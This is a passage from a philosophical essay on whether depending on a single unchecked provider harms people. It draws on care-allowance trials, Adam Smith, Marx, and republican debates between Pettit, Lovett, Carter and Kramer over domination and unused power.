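Carlson and colleagues found that the allowance group did no worse than the agency group on any health measure and did better on several, although critics had worried that untrained and unsupervised workers would put frail people in danger. In Arkansas, for instance, 5.9% of the younger allowance group reported new or worsening bedsores, compared with 12.6% of the agency group.

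The Florida results bear on Kittay's point about people who cannot direct their care. Nearly 90% of the younger adults there had developmental disabilities, and 86% had appointed a representative, yet satisfaction rose about as much as in the other states. People can evidently benefit when someone close to them manages the budget. That is encouraging for families like Kittay's, but it fits poorly with the view that the benefit comes from making one's own decisions, since in many of these cases someone else made them.

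### What else the budget changed

The two groups differed in more than how much control they had. The allowance group was also more likely to get any paid care at all, especially in Arkansas, where agencies were short of workers. *The Effects of Cash and Counseling on Personal Care Services*, an analysis of the Arkansas trial, reports that many people in the agency group received no paid help, and that those who did got only two-thirds of the services they were entitled to. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a carer at all.

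The hours of care are evidence against this as a full explanation. Younger adults in Arkansas averaged 23 hours of paid care over two weeks in both groups. Relatives and friends did less unpaid work for the allowance group, so its members had less help in total, about 97 hours against 120, yet they were much more satisfied. But nearly a third of the agency group had no paid carer, and the allowance could have raised satisfaction by getting paid care to people who would otherwise have had none, even with the same average paid hours.

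The comparison is cleaner among older people in Florida, because about the same share of each group had paid care (94.0% and 91.2%). The allowance group was again more satisfied with life (35.9% against 27.9%). But it was not clearly more satisfied with its paid personal care, and only 39% of its members were receiving the allowance when the researchers called. Something other than access to a carer seems to have helped these people, but the evidence is weaker than the Arkansas figures alone suggest.

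Money that people can spend freely also has value apart from the say it gives them. About one in ten allowance holders in Arkansas used some of the money to modify their homes, and in Florida 44% bought personal care supplies. Carlson and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch experiment in which people with cash bought more hours of help than a randomly assigned control group, because private help cost less than agency help. An agency could have offered cheaper hours or a grab rail by the bath without giving anyone more say.

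Among the older people in Arkansas who hired someone with the allowance, 57% hired a son or daughter. A daughter who has washed her mother for years is likely to turn up on time, and her wages may ease money worries in the family. If the agency had sent the daughter, the mother might have been just as pleased. But being able to choose her daughter is a kind of control, and an important one when the job is washing. We cannot tell from the trial whether the choice itself helped, or only having a relative as the helper.

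Two of the survey questions measure control more directly. Younger people in the allowance group found it easier to change their carer's schedule in Arkansas and Florida, but hardly any easier in New Jersey (37.2% against 34.6%), although satisfaction with care rose there too. The allowance also made no clear difference to unwanted help in any state, perhaps because even an employer finds it harder to tell a carer to stop when the carer is their mother. People who held the budget therefore did not always have more say over the help while they were getting it.

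The study's design may also have affected the answers. Everyone in it had applied for the allowance, so members of the agency group knew they had missed something they wanted, and disappointment may have lowered their ratings. Proxies took part in about 60% of the nine-month interviews in Arkansas and three-quarters in Florida, so some answers are another person's view of how the disabled person was doing. Neither problem could easily account for the difference in bedsores. Both could have widened the gaps of 20 or 30 percentage points in satisfaction, but neither seems likely to explain them.

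### Choices in a nursing home

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that old people in institutions decline partly because they have nothing to decide. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they tried to change the sense of control of residents at a Connecticut nursing home without changing who looked after them. The administrator told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves. These residents could make choices about their lives there, and each looked after a plant. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and tended the plants.

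Langer and Rodin reported that the first group became more alert, more active and happier. They had selected two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned one message to each. Because each message went to only one floor, the experiment could not separate the message's effect from the effects of other differences between the floors, such as a more cheerful nurse. The World Database of Happiness' entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives a sample of 45 people and a non-response rate of 51%.

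The experiment became famous for its result on deaths. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents on the floor with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other. Rodin and Langer first reported this difference as highly significant, with a test statistic of 3.14, but they had miscalculated. The correct value was 1.74, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100. In their correction, quoted by the trade magazine McKnight's in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*, they described the result as "only marginally significant" and asked readers to interpret it more cautiously.

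Even the corrected figure may overstate the strength of the evidence, because it treats the 91 residents as if each had been randomly assigned, when only the two floors were. The experiment still gives some reason to think that small choices might matter to people whose needs stay the same. But it is very weak evidence that having those choices helps them live longer, and even the effect on mood could have come from the encouraging talk or the plant rather than the choices.

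Baltes described another way a nursing home can shape its residents, "learned dependency". As Kittay summarises it, old people who acted dependently got company, while those who managed on their own got little response. A nurse will help and chat with a woman who struggles with her buttons, for example, but not with one who does them up herself. This differs from "learned helplessness", psychologists' existing term for people who stop trying because nothing they do makes a predictable difference.

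The woman with the buttons has more control than she seems to, since she has found a reliable way to bring someone to her room, but she may lose a skill she still had as a result. The staff gave their attention only to people who could not cope. If nurses also stopped to talk to residents who could cope, she would have no reason to struggle. It would be odd to say that needing help harmed her, because she didn't need it, and having no say is not quite the problem either. Observations like these leave it uncertain how far attention encourages dependence and how far the frailest residents draw the most attention.

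Help does not always have this effect. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), the psychologist Brooke Feeney asked whether people become more dependent when their partners readily accept being relied on. Using couples' own reports, laboratory observations and a six-month follow-up of their personal goals, she found that people with accepting partners tended to act more independently. Much of this evidence is correlational, and it may be easier to accept a partner's needs when they are few. Still, it counts against a general rule that accepting help makes people submissive or passive. But Feeney's couples could leave each other, which many nursing-home residents cannot do, and having an accepting partner is not the same as having control over what that partner does.

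### Separating need from control

Cash and Counseling provides the best evidence here that needing help does not account for all the harm. Because people were randomly assigned, the two groups had similar impairments at the start, but the allowance group was much better off nine months later. Oliver and Heumann were therefore right that some of the harm people attribute to disability comes from how help is organised. The evidence that control made the difference is less secure, because money, relatives' involvement and access to paid care changed at the same time. A trial could isolate the effect of control by giving everyone the same worker for the same number of hours and letting only half of them decide when she comes and what she does.

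Such a trial would still not show whether some harm remains once a person has full control. More than half of the younger allowance holders in Arkansas were not very satisfied with their lives, but most of them were poor and many were ill, which could explain their dissatisfaction. To find out whether dependence added to it, the researchers would have needed to compare them with people like Ana's neighbour, who had the same illness but no provider. For most of the needs in these studies, no such people exist, because someone who can wash and dress without help does not have the need.

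The studies also didn't test a case like the devoted nurse in the remote house, who could neglect her patient but never would. People in the agency group were unhappy with carers who had actually come late, neglected them or been rude.

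## If everyone already relies on strangers, why would relying on one provider be worse?

The people in these trials needed help that most adults can do without. But nearly everyone relies on strangers for food, clothing and electricity, and few people feel harmed by it. Getting everything from one company might therefore seem to change nothing important, since we already could not live without other people's work.

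In *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith describes how many people helped make a day-labourer's coarse woollen coat. A shepherd, a wool-comber, a dyer, a spinner and a weaver all worked on it, and sailors brought the dyes from distant countries. Making the shepherd's shears alone took a miner, a furnace-builder and a smith. Smith concluded that even the poorest person in a civilised country needs the help of many thousands of people.

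Specialisation also made the labourer richer. Smith saw a small pin factory where ten men, each doing one or a few steps, made about 48,000 pins a day. He reckoned that none of them could have made twenty in a day alone. A man who only sharpens points produces nothing useful without the other nine, but together they produce hundreds of times more than they would apart. Most people would have to give up nearly everything they own to become self-sufficient.

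People can depend on thousands of strangers and live well. The labourer's supply of coats is safe because several people can do each job, not because many people help make each coat. He needs both the spinner and the weaver, so every extra trade is another way for the supply to fail. Suppose a coat passes through ten workshops, each with a 1% chance of closing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one closes is nearly 10%. If there are two such workshops for every step, either of which could do all the work, the chance of losing at least one step falls to about 0.1%.

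### From the baron's table to the shop counter

Smith thought that having alternatives also protects people from being ordered about. Before there was much trade, a great landowner had more food than his household could eat and nothing to exchange it for, so he fed perhaps a thousand followers. They had nothing to give him in return, so they had to obey him. Smith thought his tenants were as dependent as any servant, because their rent was so low that they were living on a gift the landlord could take back. In the Scottish Highlands, a family might pay a sheep or a few shillings for land that fed it all year. Cameron of Lochiel, whose rents never came to more than £500 a year, led 800 of his people into the rebellion of 1745.

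Trade then gave landowners something to spend their surplus on. Smith wrote that they stopped supporting a thousand men in order to buy a pair of diamond buckles, and lost the authority that supporting those men had given them. A rich man in Smith's day still supported many people through his spending, but he might provide only a hundredth or a thousandth of any one person's living. A tradesman with hundreds of customers is somewhat obliged to all of them, but he "is not absolutely dependent upon any one of them". A shopper with hundreds of shops to choose from is in a similar position.

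Smith thought, however, that a person could be independent without having many alternatives. He called a tenant with a long lease "altogether independent", although the tenant had only one landlord, and the landlord could expect no service from him beyond what the lease or the law required. If terms are fixed in advance and a court will enforce them, a person can rely on one provider without obeying it. Smith believed that trade had also strengthened the courts, because landlords who had dismissed their armed followers could no longer obstruct justice. His history is a sketch that attributes almost everything to the vanity of the rich, but the lease is a useful counterexample to the idea that relying on one provider always means subjection.

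Writing in the late nineteenth century, the sociologist Émile Durkheim asks in *Division of Labor, Introduction* why individuals become more autonomous while depending more and more on society. He answers that specialisation changes what holds society together. *Organic Solidarity due to the Division of Labor* (2019), a selection from the same work, contrasts societies that bind people directly, largely through shared beliefs, with societies that bind them indirectly, through their reliance on one another. A specialised weaver can disagree with his customers about religion and still sell them cloth. He needs other people's work more than a villager in a simpler society does, but he has less need to share their beliefs.

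Durkheim thought this freedom depended on rules. The University of Regina's course notes *Sociology 318* quote his remark that "liberty itself is the product of regulation". The weaver is free to refuse a rich customer because rules prevent the customer from taking the cloth, just as Smith's leaseholder needed a court.

The change from depending on barons to depending on customers also harmed some people. Smith mentions that landlords dismissed the tenants they no longer needed, merged the farms and raised the rents of those who stayed. A dismissed tenant no longer had to follow a lord into battle, but he had to find somebody who would pay for his work.

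Karl Marx made this new position central to his account of capitalism. The *Grundrisse*, his notebooks from the late 1850s, contrasts relations of personal dependence, such as a serf's on a lord, with "personal independence founded on objective dependence", meaning that people can leave any particular master or shop but can get what they need only through things whose value nobody they deal with controls. The main one is money, through which each person carries his bond with society "in his pocket". Marx thought this independence was mostly an illusion, because one worker may become an employer but workers as a class cannot all escape the conditions they work under. He still thought it better than a tie between master and servant, and he expected it to prepare the way for a society that controlled its production jointly.

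Marx also considered what would happen if one institution replaced the market. Some reformers wanted a bank to pay producers with certificates for the hours they had worked. He argued that the certificates would function as money only if the bank bought and sold everything. It would have to set prices by determining how long each product should take to make, and keep the right goods in stock by deciding how much labour went into each industry. The bank would become the "general producer", and could either rule production as a despot or merely keep the accounts for people who owned everything in common.

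Both versions of the bank are sole providers and could hand out the same goods, but they differ in whether the recipients also control the bank. Marx thus gives a reason to fear a sole provider, but also a reason to think that being the only provider doesn't settle whether it is harmful. He also warned that if you take social power away from money, "you must give it to persons to exercise over persons".

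### Four kinds of economic dependence

Cockburn has terms for these differences. Dependence is personal when it is on a particular individual, as when a wife lives on her husband's wages. It is impersonal when a welfare recipient lives on taxes paid by people the recipient couldn't name. Cockburn also calls dependence practical when the supply is discretionary and structural when it is systematic. A mortgage applicant depends practically on a bank's decision, while a landlord's dependence on rents is structural, because property law keeps them coming in.

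The two distinctions can combine in any way. A mortgage lender is impersonal but has a good deal of discretion, while a former husband who pays maintenance under a court order is a known person with very little. This matters for Marx's contrast because leaving a personal master for an anonymous institution may not reduce the discretion a person faces. An official who can stop a claimant's benefit on a hunch has discretion closer to the baron's than to that of the leaseholder's landlord.

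Writing about Universal Credit, Cockburn noted that political changes often replace one kind of dependence with another. He cites the political theorist Carole Pateman, who observed that many women could choose only between depending on a patriarchal family and depending on a paternalistic welfare state. Universal Credit can also create personal dependence, because the state pays it to one person in each household and a partner may have to ask that person for her share. Cockburn also points to British governments that raised the inheritance tax threshold while house prices were too high for people without family money to buy. In his terms, this favours personal dependence on parents over impersonal dependence on the state.

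A reform can do more than swap one dependence for another, though. Cockburn discusses a universal basic income, a regular payment that everybody would receive without conditions. People would depend on the payment, but officials would have no individual claims to decide, and workers could hold out for better terms from employers. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch, a critic of basic income, objects that people would still need employers for what is valuable in work apart from the wage. Even so, both officials and employers would have less power over them.

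Cockburn complains that the word "interdependence" is too vague to describe particular relationships, and this matters most when they are unequal. Political theorists often use the word for an ideal of equality and reciprocity, so it can make an unequal relationship sound fair. A warehouse worker and her employer rely on each other, but the employer may hardly notice if she leaves, while she may be unable to pay the rent if it dismisses her. An employer whose machines could do everything would not need her at all. Calling them interdependent is true but leaves out the inequality, which is what she would most want to change. Cockburn agrees with Gourevitch that when one side has overwhelming bargaining power, interdependence becomes a power relationship that may amount to domination.

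Kittay compares farmers, whom we hardly ever meet, with carers, who control intimate details of a person's day. This difference is also a reason not to treat all reliance as alike. Having many providers protects people less in care than in food. If ten carers take turns to wash a woman, each has less power over her than a single carer would, but she must undress in front of ten people and teach each of them how to lift her. If a good carer leaves, she can lose trust that took months to build, however many agencies are willing to send a replacement.

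Food suits the argument from universal interdependence because one farmer's wheat is much like another's and a shop can sell it without learning anything about the customer. But even someone whose food comes from thousands of farmers may depend on a single shopkeeper. If the shopkeeper in a village with one shop bans a customer who cannot travel, the farmers are no help to her.

### Ten suppliers or one

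Moving from many providers to one can leave someone better off but with more to lose if they are refused. Suppose a household has ten suppliers, and each provides goods worth 10 a week more to it than it pays, or 100 in total. If one refuses to serve it, the household can find a replacement at a cost of 1. A sole supplier then offers goods worth 120 a week more than the household would pay. Switching would make the household 20 a week richer, but because nobody could replace the new supplier, a single refusal would lose it 120 instead of 1.

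If refusals are only occasional accidents, the household may do well to accept. Let p be the chance that each supplier fails to deliver in a given week. With ten suppliers, the household can expect 100 − 10p, because each failure loses it 1. With one, it can expect 120 − 120p. The two are equal when p is 2/11, so the sole supplier is better on average unless it fails more than about 18% of the time. But averages are a poor guide for goods that people can't go without, because a high average would not make up for Ana going two months without her medicine.

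Suppliers can also threaten to refuse service unless the household gives them more. Any one of the ten suppliers can demand extra money or favours worth up to 1 before the household does better to go elsewhere. If all ten do so separately, the household still keeps 90. The sole supplier can demand up to the full 120. Once it takes more than 20, the household is worse off than with ten suppliers charging their original prices. It might demand money, or that the household vote a certain way or stop complaining about deliveries. Republicans would object to this power even if the supplier never used it.

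The household could protect itself a little by storing the extra goods. If it put aside 20 a week for a year, it would have 1,040, enough to replace almost nine weeks of deliveries. That would give it time to negotiate or appeal, but it would still have no other provider when the goods ran out. Storage also doesn't work for electricity or for help getting out of bed.

But ten suppliers are safer than one only if they act separately. If they agree to supply nothing to anybody who quarrels with one of them, a household refused by one now loses 100. The same can happen without an agreement. If every employer in a town refuses to hire union members, each for its own reasons, an organiser who loses her job is as stuck as if they had conspired. Gourevitch and other "labour republicans", who apply the republican idea of domination to work, see the whole labour market this way. A worker can leave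 any employer, but if she owns no land or business, she must work for one of them.

The suppliers may also share a supplier. If ten bakeries buy flour from the same mill, a customer whom one baker treats badly can go to another, but all ten will run out of bread if the mill stops delivering. The mill can also raise its price to every bakery at once, and the customers may never learn that it exists. The table compares the four arrangements. Its last column shows what the household keeps if whoever has power over it takes as much as possible.

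| Arrangement | Weekly value | Cost of a refusal | Least the household keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent suppliers | 100 | 1 | 90 |
| One supplier | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Ten suppliers acting together | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Ten suppliers with one source | 100 | 1 from a supplier, 100 from the source | 0 |

A household with ten colluding suppliers has a worse deal than one with a sole supplier that treats it decently, because it is 20 a week poorer and almost as exposed. Its safety depends on how many suppliers would still deliver if a particular person wanted to cut it off, rather than on how many suppliers there are.

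The zero in the sole supplier's row also holds only if nothing restrains the supplier. If the law obliges it to deliver on published terms, as Smith's lease obliged the landlord, a household wrongfully refused loses only what it goes without until a court steps in. If the supplier lives on its customers' payments, it loses income by refusing them, and a few thousand households acting together could hurt it. A unilateral provider, one that sets the terms alone and needs nothing its recipients could withhold, faces neither restraint. The argument from universal interdependence doesn't cover such a provider, because none of the shepherds and weavers who helped make the labourer's coat was one.

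### When nobody decides

Dependence may also harm people who don't depend on a unilateral provider. Llaguno's idea of "alienated dependence" concerns people whom the market constrains even though no single provider decides anything.

Llaguno develops Marx's "objective dependence" by drawing on the philosopher Carol Gould, who found three forms of it in the *Grundrisse*. People depend on money because they can get what they need only through exchange. Workers depend on capital because they own no workplace and must sell their labour to people who do. They also depend on machinery, which takes over their skills and sets the pace of their work. People create all three through their own activity but experience them as outside forces that nobody can change. Llaguno illustrates this with Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no way to "buck the market". The remark is right that anyone who ignores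 prices will suffer for it, but people made the market's rules and could change them.

This kind of constraint affects people we would not usually call dependent. Llaguno draws on the historian Ellen Meiksins Wood, who argued that the market compels even capitalists and workers' cooperatives. For example, bakers who own their bakery might want to close on Sundays to be with their children, but they would lose too many customers to survive if the bakery across the road stayed open. The bakers across the road are in the same position. So both bakeries open on Sundays, although nobody ordered them to and all the bakers would prefer the day off.

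Llaguno gives the example of Gerard, an older man who loses his job in an economic crisis, cannot find another and lives on state benefits. She argues that he still depends on capital, because the state that supports him depends on profitable businesses. If profits fall, his benefits may be at risk even if no official wishes him harm. A secure legal right would stop a spiteful official from taking his benefits away, but perhaps would not protect them if the state's budget shrank.

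Labour republicans are reluctant to say that a market can dominate anyone when no person is responsible. Gourevitch argues that there are people behind the structure, since somebody has to defend the property rules that keep workers dependent. The political theorist William Clare Roberts complains that nobody has explained how an abstraction could dominate people. Llaguno replies that people do carry out these relations, but the effects go beyond what any of them intends. A traffic jam is a rough analogy, since it consists entirely of drivers but we could not explain why it formed by asking which of them wanted it.

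To test the claim about unilateral providers, suppose the bakers instead open on Sundays because the only mill in the region will not sell them flour otherwise. They earn the same and lose the same time with their children. If losing that time harms them when the mill requires it, it is hard to see why it would not harm them when they open because of competition.

The bakers lose their Sundays because of the terms on which they rely on customers, and those terms could be different. A local law closing all bakeries on Sundays would solve their problem at once. A defender of the claim could say that the real cause is scarcity, since a farmer living alone on poor land might also have to work on Sundays, and he depends on nobody. But the farmer's case is different, because an agreement with his neighbours would not improve his soil. Gourevitch's reply doesn't support the claim either. Even if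 lawmakers and property owners are responsible for the bakers' position, they are not unilateral providers, because lawmakers need votes and owners need workers.

The claim is therefore too strong. But the mill's owner can do things to the bakers that competition cannot. The owner can make them open on Sundays while letting their rival close, then reverse the decision a week later. The owner can also make demands unrelated to flour, such as insisting that they dismiss a baker who criticised the mill. Competition pushes every bakery in roughly the same direction, and only as far as customers will reward. One advantage of depending on the mill is that its owner might give the bakers a day off for a funeral, which a market never will. But they would have to ask, and they would have reason to stay on good terms with the owner in case they needed to ask again.

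Llaguno's argument also doesn't show that all market pressure is harmful. A bakery that loses customers because its bread is stale is under pressure, and the town eats better as a result. She says little about what unalienated dependence would look like in practice. Marx's bank shows why the question is hard, since any institution that relieved people of market pressure would have to decide much of what prices now determine. She hopes that people could settle the terms of their dependence together. A town that votes to close its bakeries on Sundays does this on a small scale. Some bakers may dislike the result, but they can argue against it and vote again, which they could not do with the mill.

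## Does a provider's unchecked power do harm if it is never used?

In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on people, which comes from society. He thought that depending on things takes away nobody's freedom and teaches no vices, whereas depending on people corrupts master and slave alike. A boy who must ask his tutor for an apple, for example, may soon learn to flatter and resent him, but he has nobody to flatter or resent when a stone is too heavy to lift. Rousseau proposed putting law in the place of individuals. If laws were as inflexible as nature, he wrote, dependence on people would become dependence on things again.

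The woman stuck on her stairlift depends on a thing, while the bakers who needed flour from the only mill depended on what its owner chose to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) similarly argues that complaints of domination are always about other people, so weather and disease dominate us only metaphorically. The mill's owner gave orders, but it is harder to say what is wrong, if anything, when the person in control never does anything unwelcome.

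### The kindly master

Republicans usually begin with an enslaved man whose master never strikes him, gives him no orders and lets him come and go. If freedom is the absence of interference, this man seems to have plenty of it. But *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* quotes Cicero as writing that the most miserable thing about slavery is that even a master who is not oppressive "can be so should he wish".

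Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, argue that a slave does everything with his master's permission, because he can do as he likes only while his master remains well disposed. They say the same of wives under nineteenth-century Anglo-American marriage law, whose husbands were sometimes kind. The slave of a kind master may be better off than the slave of a cruel one, but both masters dominate their slaves in the same sense. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that a worker has latitude but not liberty if her employer lets her say what she likes at election time but could sack her for talking about politics.

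In *Liberty as Independence* (2025), the historian Quentin Skinner traces this idea from Roman law to the English-speaking politics of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. For most of that time, he argues, being free meant not living at the mercy of another's will. The view that freedom is simply the absence of restraint replaced this one only in the late eighteenth century, as writers in Britain answered supporters of the American and French revolutions. Pettit agrees with Skinner that republicans were never the only people to hold the older idea, but he prefers the word "independency" because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency.

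Some of the older writers admired self-sufficiency. Richard Price praised American farmers who wore homespun and lived off their own land. Coffee (2018), in *Independence as Relational Freedom*, argues that Price's friend Mary Wollstonecraft meant something different by independence. In the sense Coffee draws from her work, an old man who lives on a pension is independent if he has a right to it rather than receiving it as charity. A severely disabled person with a right to care is independent too. Republicans who follow Wollstonecraft therefore do not disagree with Kittay about people's need for help.

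### What counts as unchecked power

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Pettit's original definition of domination, from 1997, which sets three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so arbitrarily;
3. the interference would affect choices that are otherwise open to the other.

Pettit counts removing an option as interference, along with penalizing it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In his recent work, domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects the "basic liberties". These are choices that matter for a good life in a given society and that everyone can have at the same time, such as speaking, moving house and obtaining material resources.

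Pettit calls a power to interfere "arbitrary" when nothing checks it, so even a wise and fair master has arbitrary power. He later replaced the word with "uncontrolled". Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) illustrates control with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. The friend interferes with his drinking but does not dominate him, because the man set the terms. If the friend imposed the same delay for his own reasons, even kind ones, the friend would dominate him.

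The check must also be external to the person with the power, since a master who has resolved never to strike can change his mind. Lovett and Pettit report that some republicans want the person at risk to control that power, directly or indirectly, while others accept suitable laws or control by people who take her side. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* shows why an external check matters in a hospital. A published visiting policy is better for patients than a ward manager who decides each day whom to let in, but patients still depend on the manager's goodwill if the manager can rewrite the policy at will.

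No society can protect people completely, so Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People should be able to look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel, since a timid citizen may look away from everyone and a brave slave may stare his master down. Luck reports that the philosopher Robert Sparrow used the test to argue that even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate us.

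### Where dependence comes in

Frank Lovett, another republican, includes dependence in his definition of domination. According to the definition, quoted in *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*, people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship that gives somebody else arbitrary power over them. They are more dependent the more they would lose or risk by leaving the relationship, or the less practical leaving would be.

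Domination in this sense requires both dependence and arbitrary power. Ana can do without any one pharmacy, even a spiteful one, and the law restrains the public service, so neither dominates her as the company does. Even if she needed the public service more, it would not dominate her as long as the courts enforced the law.

Stopping a free supply is less obviously interference. Lovett and Pettit mention someone who fears a colleague because the colleague has the deciding vote on her pay rise, but they do not treat that vote as a power to interfere. If stopping Ana's medicine were like refusing a pay rise, then by Pettit's definition the company would not dominate her, however completely she relied on the company.

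*Civic Republican Medical Ethics* gives reasons to treat her case differently. On republican accounts, a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes, and so does a monopolist who charges an extortionate price. Withholding an extra benefit, such as more sessions of psychotherapy, ordinarily does not count as interference. Lovett, however, sees no deep difference between the power to worsen someone's choices and the power to improve them, since a huge retailer can control its suppliers through offers alone.

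The company can also attach conditions. If it threatened to stop Ana's medicine unless she voted a certain way, it would be penalising one of her options. On Pettit's account that is interference, even if simply ending the supply is not. Anyone who can withhold something vital can make such threats, so the republican case against the company does not depend on counting every refusal to help as interference.

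### When refusal is very unlikely

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that unused power reduces freedom in itself. As Simpson summarises their view, a theory of freedom as non-interference can explain everything valuable in the republican theory if it accounts for how probable interference is over time. They also consider which actions a person can combine. A slave who can speak his mind only if he flatters his master afterwards cannot both speak his mind and refrain from flattery, so he is less free even if the master never interferes. But a slave whose master would leave him alone whatever he did has lost no such combination.

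The disagreement becomes clearer if we split the chance of a stoppage into two parts:

chance of a stoppage = chance that the provider wants one × chance that it succeeds if it wants one

Suppose the chance that the company will want to stop Ana's medicine in a given year is 1 in 10,000, and nothing could prevent the company from doing so. In the public service, the chance that some official will want to stop it is 1 in 100, but appeals and courts block nine in ten attempts.

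| | Wants to stop it (yearly) | Succeeds if it wants to | Stoppage (yearly) | Stoppage within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 1 in 10,000 | Certain | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| The public service | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |

If freedom is judged by the chance of interference, Ana is freer with the company, at least where her medicine is concerned. Republicans judge by the middle column instead. Lovett and Pettit say that protecting someone means making it more probable that a powerful party will not interfere "no matter how inclined" it is to do so. They deny that they neglect probability, since they want the protection itself to be as reliable as possible, but they refuse to count the provider's good mood as part of that protection.

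If Ana cared only about survival, she would be right to choose the company. Pettit can agree, because he thinks there are two reasons for concern. One is the probability of interference, which is less worrying the lower it is. The other is that she is under somebody's power, which is true however unlikely that power is to be used. Carter and Kramer accept only the first reason.

Some familiar republican arguments do not settle whether unused power does harm. Coffee recalls why earlier writers distrusted goodwill. A gentle king might have a cruel successor, and when a master died after promising his slaves their freedom, the executor often ignored the promise. These warnings are good, but they show that interference was more likely than it seemed, which would matter to Carter and Kramer too. Kramer tries to remove such doubts by imagining a gentle giant who could overpower everyone around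 him but wants only to forage and meditate alone. According to Simpson, Kramer thinks that the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free. If they really have nothing to fear and no need to please him, a republican can add only that they live as they do because he lets them.

The probability view also has awkward results. It implies that if the kindly master can be trusted completely, his slave is almost as free as anybody else. It also implies that a slave could gain freedom by making his master fond of him, whereas Pettit insists that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Carter and Kramer can reply that such a slave loses the option of being rude, but a naturally charming man who likes his master loses very little by giving that up.

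Some republicans have moved closer to the critics' position. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) describes republicanism as the view that people are unfree if they face a risk of arbitrary interference, and tries to clarify the role of probability judgements in it. On that version, Ana's freedom could depend on how likely the company is to act, although the risk would still have to come from a power that nobody controls.

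### Could everybody gang up on you?

Another objection is that unchecked power is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the political theorist Keith Dowding, who observed that some coalition of others could always stop any given person from doing what she wants. If the possibility of interference is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated, and nobody has much reason to complain.

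Simpson develops this with the example of a slave who has three masters. No master can overpower him alone, but any two can together. In one version, one master is eager to attack and the other two are kind, so the slave plainly needs to keep both kind masters on his side. In another, all three are kind. Two would have to turn against him before he could be overpowered, but he still lives as he does only with their joint permission, and it is still sensible to please them. Simpson concludes that the masters dominate him as a group even though no single master does.

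He draws a parallel with a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who takes water from a village well that higher castes also use. The man is strong enough to fight off one attacker, but not two. Suppose the villagers then come to reject caste completely, and he fetches water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and republicans say that other people's convictions cannot make anyone free.

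Simpson also argues that republicans cannot simply deny that a loose collection of people has power. They rely on the people to keep the state in check, by revolution if necessary, although the people are not a single organised body. If the people have this power, Simpson says, they must also have it against any individual, and if they lack it, the state dominates everyone. Niko Kolodny has also argued that republicans make domination inescapable. In a passage that Pettit quotes, he says you would quite plausibly suffer an invasion of your rights if everyone else turned against you.

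Lovett and Pettit reply that a set of people who might form a team does not yet have a team's power. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her successfully if they worked together. But even if two of them wanted to, each would have to know that the other did, each would have to know that the other knew, and they would need a plan that both could see. Strangers rarely meet these conditions, and in a healthy society it is dangerous to look for accomplices. But the conditions held in many cafés in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all knew that if one of them told a black visitor to leave, the rest would back him up. Lovett and Pettit say that those customers dominated the visitor even if they let him drink his coffee.

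Pettit puts the distinction more generally in his 2026 paper. If an existing agent could interfere with you, you are already under its power. If such an agent does not yet exist but could come to exist, you have reason to worry only so far as that is probable. Carter might ask why probability should matter for a team that has not formed but not for a master who has not turned nasty. Pettit can answer that the master needs only to change his own mind, while the would-be attacker also needs a partner he may never find.

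That answer works well for strangers in a park but less well for people who know one another. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave with three kind masters may have good reason to fear them, because any two could easily team up. They attribute that fear to the probability that a dominating team will form, not to domination itself. The distinction may not matter much to the slave, who has to be just as careful either way.

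Lovett and Pettit say of the people as a whole that citizens ready to resist an unconstitutional government would probably condemn anyone who tried to turn a crowd on a random individual. This is plausible, but it relies on what citizens believe. The others' disapproval is an outside check on each citizen, but not on all of them together. Simpson seems right that no institution could protect a person if nearly everyone wanted to harm her, and that freedom therefore rests partly on other people's decency.

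Dorothea Gädeke, another republican, answers the coalition objection differently. According to Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Gädeke holds that the ability to interfere is domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality of power. On this view, random neighbours would not dominate the jogger, but the café customers would. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that Gädeke is now describing social hierarchy rather than domination.

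### The household and its ten suppliers

The household with ten independent suppliers could lose all of them in one week if they all happened to refuse it. If that possibility were enough for domination, the ten suppliers would dominate the household just as a sole supplier would. Smith's shopper, with hundreds of shops to choose from, would be no freer than the baron's followers. Since everyone depends on others, everyone would be dominated, and a republican could not explain why relying on a single company is worse.

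Lovett and Pettit distinguish shoppers, who move prices without anyone intending it, from boycotters, who agree to act together against a particular target. Suppliers can be in either position. Thousands of shops that compete for customers have no shared wish to starve anyone and no easy way to arrange it, and any shop that kept selling to someone the others refused would gain a customer. Ten bakers who have lunch together every week are much closer to being a team. If they already understand that each will turn away anyone who quarrels with another, they dominate the town even if they have never refused anybody. A sole supplier has the same power without needing an agreement with anyone.

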